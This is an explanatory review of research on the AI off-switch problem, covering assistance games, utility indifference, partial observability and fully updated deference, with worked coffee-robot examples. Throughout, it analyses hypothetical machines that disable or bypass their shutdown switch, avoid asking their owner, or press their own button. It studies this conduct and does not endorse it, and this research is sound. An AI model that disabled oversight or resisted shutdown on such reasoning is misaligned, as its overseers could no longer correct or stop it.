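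This rule assumes that people are no more careful when the stakes are high, whereas an earlier model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumes that they are. In that model, the human allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where β measures how prone she is to mistakes. As β approaches 0 she becomes rational, and as it grows her choices approach coin flips. With β at 10, the owner allows the robot to grind the beans 73 percent of the time when grinding is worth +10 and 12 percent of the time when it is worth −20. Deferring then yields about 5.4, so the robot asks her. With β at 20, the figures are 62 and 27 percent, deferring yields about 3.9, and the robot grinds the beans without asking.

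### Why a human is different from lightning

In Theorem 2, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues separate what the robot gains from human judgment from what it loses by being interrupted. They assume that its beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures how uncertain it is. Then

Δ = σ²E[π̇] − |μ|Pr(C).

C is a correction, in which the human overrides what the robot would have done by itself, and Pr(C) is its probability. The robot would lose |μ|Pr(C) if corrections came at random. E[π̇] is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value to her rises. A robot gains from deferring to someone who can tell good actions from bad ones, and it gains more when it is less sure itself, so σ² multiplies this rate.

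The formula comes from a property of the normal distribution, which makes the value of deferring, E[*U* × π(*U*)], equal to μE[π] + σ²E[π̇]. If μ is positive, the robot's best alternative is to act directly, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ from the value of deferring leaves σ²E[π̇] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that the human switches the robot off. If μ is negative, the best alternative is for the robot to switch itself off, which is worth 0. The human then corrects the robot by letting it act, which happens with probability E[π], so μE[π] equals −|μ|Pr(C).

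The bean robot's beliefs have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12. If they followed a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, and the human were rational, Δ would be about 4.53 − 1.48 = 3.05. If lightning switched the robot off as often as the human would, the robot would lose the 1.48 without gaining the 4.53, because lightning strikes don't depend on the guests.

### How unsure should the robot be?

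A very uncertain robot can be useless, even if it seems safer. The human in the game can only allow the robot's proposed action or switch the robot off. A robot with no idea whether she wants coffee, tea or quiet will often propose the wrong thing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a designer who knows how tastes vary among customers and builds a robot that gets an imperfect signal of what its own customer wants. The robot was most valuable to the customer when it was exactly as uncertain as the signal justified. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to defer but eventually made it less valuable, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

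The bean robot can do worse by being either too sure or not sure enough that grinding is good. Suppose the correct probability is 80 percent, but the designers have made the robot 99 percent sure. It will bypass an owner who errs 5 percent of the time, and its average payoff will be 4 instead of the 7.4 it would get by deferring. If they have made it only 67 percent sure, it will defer to an owner who errs 40 percent of the time and average 3.2, when bypassing the owner would give 4. Overconfidence lowers the payoff more in this example, and it also takes away the owner's chance to stop the robot.

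Designers therefore need a machine whose uncertainty is about right, which is hard to achieve. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games were mainly a tool for analysis, and that building the AI systems of 2021 as solutions to such games would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk. He thought the methods then available could not track the right kind of uncertainty in a system powerful enough to be a threat.

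### Making a robot indifferent instead

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had tried to solve the problem without relying on uncertainty. They called a machine corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and studied a machine with a shutdown button. The machine has one utility function for normal operation and another that rewards it for shutting down after someone presses the button. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the machine has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If the reward is too high, it has a reason to get them to press it, perhaps by doing harm on purpose.

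They wanted a machine with no reason to do either. It should also shut down when told to, make sure that any machines it builds do the same, and otherwise do its job. Their main candidate was a version of utility indifference, an idea from Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford. In *Utility indifference* (2010), Armstrong imagined a person watching an AI, ready to press a detonator. The AI would have a reason to take control of the detonator or the person, unless it was indifferent to what the person did. In the 2015 version, a machine that shuts down gets as much utility as it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The coffee robot would then value being switched off as much as carrying on, so it would gain nothing by disabling the switch.

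But such a machine also has no reason to protect the switch. Soares and colleagues showed that it would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to ensure that equipment it built would also shut down. It can also have a reason to press its own button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The machine now expects 10 when nobody presses the button, so it also gets 10 when the arm presses it.

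The uncertain robot has a positive reason to keep its switch working. The bean robot expects a payoff of 4 if the switch is broken and 8 if it works and the owner is rational, so it would give up anything worth less than 4 to repair a broken switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think Soares and colleagues reached a different result because their model in effect treats a press as a random event, unrelated to whether the action is good. If the bean robot's owner decided whether to press the switch based on a coin toss, deferring would yield 2, and the robot would do better to act directly.

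Soares and colleagues had already considered making a machine uncertain about its utility function, and doubted that this would be enough. They imagined programmers who tell a machine to maximize people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by saying when they are dissatisfied. The machine would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist being turned off if the programmers tried to stop it from drugging people. The machine is uncertain about what satisfies people, but the programmers' mistake was to make satisfaction the goal. The off-switch game assumes that no such mistake has been made, because it defines the robot's payoff as whatever is actually good for the human.

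## When an uncertain machine might still not defer

The theorem that an uncertain robot never does worse by deferring also assumes that the human knows whether the action is good for her. The bean robot's owner can usually tell whether she wants coffee, but she may be a much worse judge of a plan that a machine has based on information she has never seen.

### When the robot knows something its owner doesn't

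In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues gave the human and the robot different information, but still assumed that the two share a payoff and that the human is rational. In their main example, a woman asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant gets either legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

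| Her computer | Run legacy code | Run modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay where they are) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her answer can depend only on her version. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees, and the average payoff over all four cases is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. She makes no mistake. She refuses on version 1.0 because the code might crash her computer, and the assistant bypasses her when it knows the code won't.

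If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would approve only the two good combinations. It could then always ask, and the average payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a robot never needs to bypass a rational human if it can tell her everything it has observed. But a robot that can communicate only a little can defer less than it would if it couldn't communicate at all. The next table adapts one of their examples. The robot knows which of three programs it has, the owner knows which of four computers she has, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

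| Her computer | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| B | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| C | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| D | +10 | +10 | +10 |

If the robot cannot send messages, it does best to ask every time. The owner approves only if she has computer D, for an average of 2.5. Now suppose the robot can show a red or a green light when it asks. Its best plan is to show red for program 1 and green for program 2, so that she approves the first on computers A and D and the second on B and D. It has no light left for program 3, so it runs that one without asking. The average rises to 3.29, compared with 3.25 if it asked about program 3 with the green light. With a third light, it would go back to asking every time and average 3.46. (Garber and colleagues' own numbers amount to a 1 where the table has 1.5, and the robot then does equally well by asking about program 3.)

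"The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game" describes cases in which the robot defers less often after the human gets more information, or after the robot gets less. A designer therefore can't assume that a better-informed owner will keep more control.

In the model, the owner is better off on average when the robot bypasses her. But Garber and colleagues argue that a model's payoffs may leave out things she cares about, so a robot that avoids shutdown to maximize them could still harm her. They don't know how often such cases would arise in practice. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, accept that the problem undermines both the original guarantee and their own version of it. They point out that a human and a robot that want the same thing can still choose differently if they have different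 beliefs about the world, and they leave the solution to future work.

### Robots that would rather not ask

Even a well-informed owner cannot help a robot that avoids learning what she thinks. Good's proof that free information does no harm applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs correctly. Neth argues that a robot might not meet either condition.

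Designers might want a cautious robot that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility describes such agents. The calculation starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. An ordinary maximizer of expected utility multiplies by the probability itself. A cautious agent might square the probability, so a 90 percent chance of an improvement counts as 81 percent.

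Suppose a cautious bean robot is 95 percent sure that grinding the beans is worth +10 and not −20. Grinding them without asking is worth −20 + 0.95² × 30 = 7.1 to it. The robot can also ask its owner, who gives the wrong answer 15 percent of the time, and then decide for itself. If she says no, its confidence will fall to 77 percent. Grinding will then be worth −20 + 0.77² × 30 = −2.2, so it will stop. Before it asks, the robot has an 80.75 percent chance of ending up with +10 and a 0.75 percent chance of −20, and otherwise it gets 0. Asking is therefore worth −20 + 0.9925² × 20 + 0.8075² × 10 = 6.2, less than the 7.1 from not asking. The robot avoids asking because a mistaken no would stop it from doing something that is probably good. An ordinary maximizer would lose nothing by hearing the answer, because at 77 percent it would still grind the beans.

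Neth makes a similar point about robots that use a range of probabilities when they lack the evidence for an exact one, since agents that dislike this kind of ambiguity can also prefer not to know. A robot also can't be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Computing an exact update is at least as hard as finding the shortest route through a long list of cities, so real machines must approximate it. A sensible machine would also allow for faults in its own hardware. Any chance of a wrong update, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

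These problems would matter much less if people never made mistakes. Deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the truth turns out to be. Even a cautious robot would therefore defer, as long as it simply carried out the human's decision.

Neth also considers robots that meet Good's conditions but aren't certain to learn what the human prefers. Random human error already weakens the incentive to defer, and he adds that an answer can also mislead because of a noisy microphone, a lie or self-deception. In the hotel example with values from −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 − 41*ε*, where *ε* is the probability of a misleading answer. The robot therefore books without asking once *ε* exceeds about 1.2 percent.

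That threshold depends on the robot's prior. Russell wanted uncertain machines because designers cannot write down a correct objective, but Neth thinks a correct prior is presumably just as hard to write down. He borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot with a strange prior could be confident that people would accept this, expect some of their objections to be misleading, and go ahead without asking. This criticism is harder to answer than the one about cautious robots because it doesn't depend on an unusual decision theory.

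Benavoli and his co-authors offer partial replies in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). They ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's tastes from 30 imperfect choices. Three methods of tracking uncertainty, some much cruder than others, led to similar decisions, while a robot that kept only its single best guess never deferred. Approximate updating may therefore be good enough in practice, although Neth's complaint was about the guarantee. They also proved that the human has no reason to lie to a robot that shares her payoff. That doesn't help with people who deceive themselves, and Benavoli's team expects that deception could return when several people are involved.

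### Learning without the human

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what its owner wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. The bean robot could check its owner's calendar for guests. If the calendar is always right, acting on it yields 8, the same as deferring to a rational owner. But if she errs 5 percent of the time, deferring yields only 7.4. The robot would then do better to disable the switch before checking the calendar, because a working switch would only expose it to her mistakes.

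Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer only while people can tell it something it cannot learn another way. A capable machine could plan to stay on, gather all the evidence it can about human values, and then maximize its best estimate of them. It may calculate that this is better than letting someone switch it off halfway. The difficulty remains even though, as Thorstad points out, a request to shut down is itself evidence of what people want, because the machine may expect to have better evidence.

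If the robot's estimate were correct, its owner would lose control but otherwise get what she wanted. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) (CIRL is the original abbreviation for assistance games), Ryan Carey constructed scenarios in which the estimate is wrong because a programmer made an error in the robot's model of human values. The error removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

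Suppose the bean robot's designers considered only two possibilities, that the owner wants coffee or that she is saving the beans for guests. The beans are actually moldy, but the calendar shows no guests, so the robot becomes certain that grinding is worth +10. When the owner reaches for the switch, its model can explain this only as a mistake. If the robot thinks she errs 2 percent of the time, it expects 9.8 from deferring and 10 from disabling the switch, so it disables the switch and makes her coffee from the moldy beans.

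Soares and colleagues describe a machine that drugs people to satisfy them, and it fails in the same way. More evidence doesn't help either machine, because the truth is not among the possibilities it considers. A designer could reserve some probability for reasons nobody has thought of, but the robot would still need a sensible estimate of how bad those might be. Carey argued for machines that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, a machine might obey as long as one small, carefully checked component works, even if the rest of its model is wrong.

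### Working out values from behavior

A robot that considers the right possibilities still has to tell them apart by watching people. Russell acknowledges that people are irrational and weak-willed, which makes their behavior ambiguous. Someone who drinks coffee at midnight and then lies awake may value coffee more than sleep, or may value sleep more and lack self-control. The robot will brew the coffee if it assumes the first and hide the beans if it assumes the second. Watching the person for more nights won't show which is right unless the robot already knows something about how people fail to act on what they value.

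Choices can also fail to show how much people care. Benavoli and colleagues note that consistent choices between pairs of options reveal only the order in which someone ranks them. That order isn't enough for the bean robot, which acts or defers depending on whether spoiling the guests' coffee is twice or ten times as bad as a cup now is good.

Russell's other worries in the article are about people who disagree and people who are malicious. The off-switch game includes neither problem, because it has only one human, whose good is the robot's only aim. If one member of a household wants coffee and another is saving the beans, either one reaching for the switch shows only what that person wants. A burglar who tries to switch off a security robot gives it good evidence of what the burglar wants, so the robot needs some other reason to ignore the attempt.

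*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, 2017) shows that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can do better for them than one that follows their literal orders. This advantage shrinks or disappears when the robot is wrong about what they care about or how rational they are. The paper suggests that robots should decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience. This is sensible advice for a household robot, but it no longer relies on uncertainty alone to produce obedience.

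Most early work on assistance games used only a few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports an experiment with around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. An AI assistant tried to help a simulated person build a structure without seeing the plan. It predicted what the person would do and what she was trying to build, then used these predictions to plan its own moves.

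On structures the assistant had not seen in training, the pair completed 79.8 percent of the goal on average. The assistant contributed 27.0 percent, and the simulated person took 158 actions. The assistant outperformed one trained with a carefully tuned version of a standard reinforcement learning method, and it also reduced the number of actions human players needed. So a machine can be useful while it is unsure of its goal, even when there are far too many possible goals to list. But the experiment did not test whether the assistant would let someone switch it off, and a person's goal is easier to infer from a half-finished building than from most human behavior.

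Developers train the leading language models of 2026 differently. They first train a model to predict text, then adjust it with rewards. Some rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, and others come from human judgments. In the common method that Benavoli and colleagues describe, people choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. During training, this score plays much the same role as a fixed objective. A language model trained this way may ask what a user means, but nothing in the method requires it to keep track of its uncertainty about the user's goals and plan accordingly.

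### People who cannot decide

Benavoli and colleagues think the usual way of collecting these judgments is flawed because it forces people to choose even when they can't. Suppose the owner of the bean robot is offered coffee at nine in the evening. She would enjoy the taste but sleep worse, and she has no settled way of weighing the two. If she has to answer, she may say yes on Monday and no on Tuesday. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the change as a mistake.

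As in the original game, a robot that is certain of its owner's utility never defers to her if she makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove that uncertainty is still necessary, but not sufficient, for a robot to defer to fallible people when it has learned their tastes from their choices.

Their remedy is to let people say that they cannot compare two options. The robot then learns several utility functions, here one for taste and one for sleep, and in one version it ranks one option above another only if every function agrees. When the human is rational in this broader sense, no alternative ranks above deferring. This is weaker than the original theorem, because deferring still may not be the best option. At nine in the evening, the robot cannot rank making coffee against doing nothing. Benavoli and colleagues assume that it then takes no action, but a robot that acted in such cases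 would bypass its owner.

One proposal is that a robot should rank obeying the shutdown command above all its other goals, rather than relying on uncertainty alone. No amount of coffee could then outweigh the command. A large fixed bonus for obedience would not be enough. If each cup of coffee is worth 10, a bonus of 50 outweighs one cup but not six. The proposal leaves open how to build this ranking into a real system.
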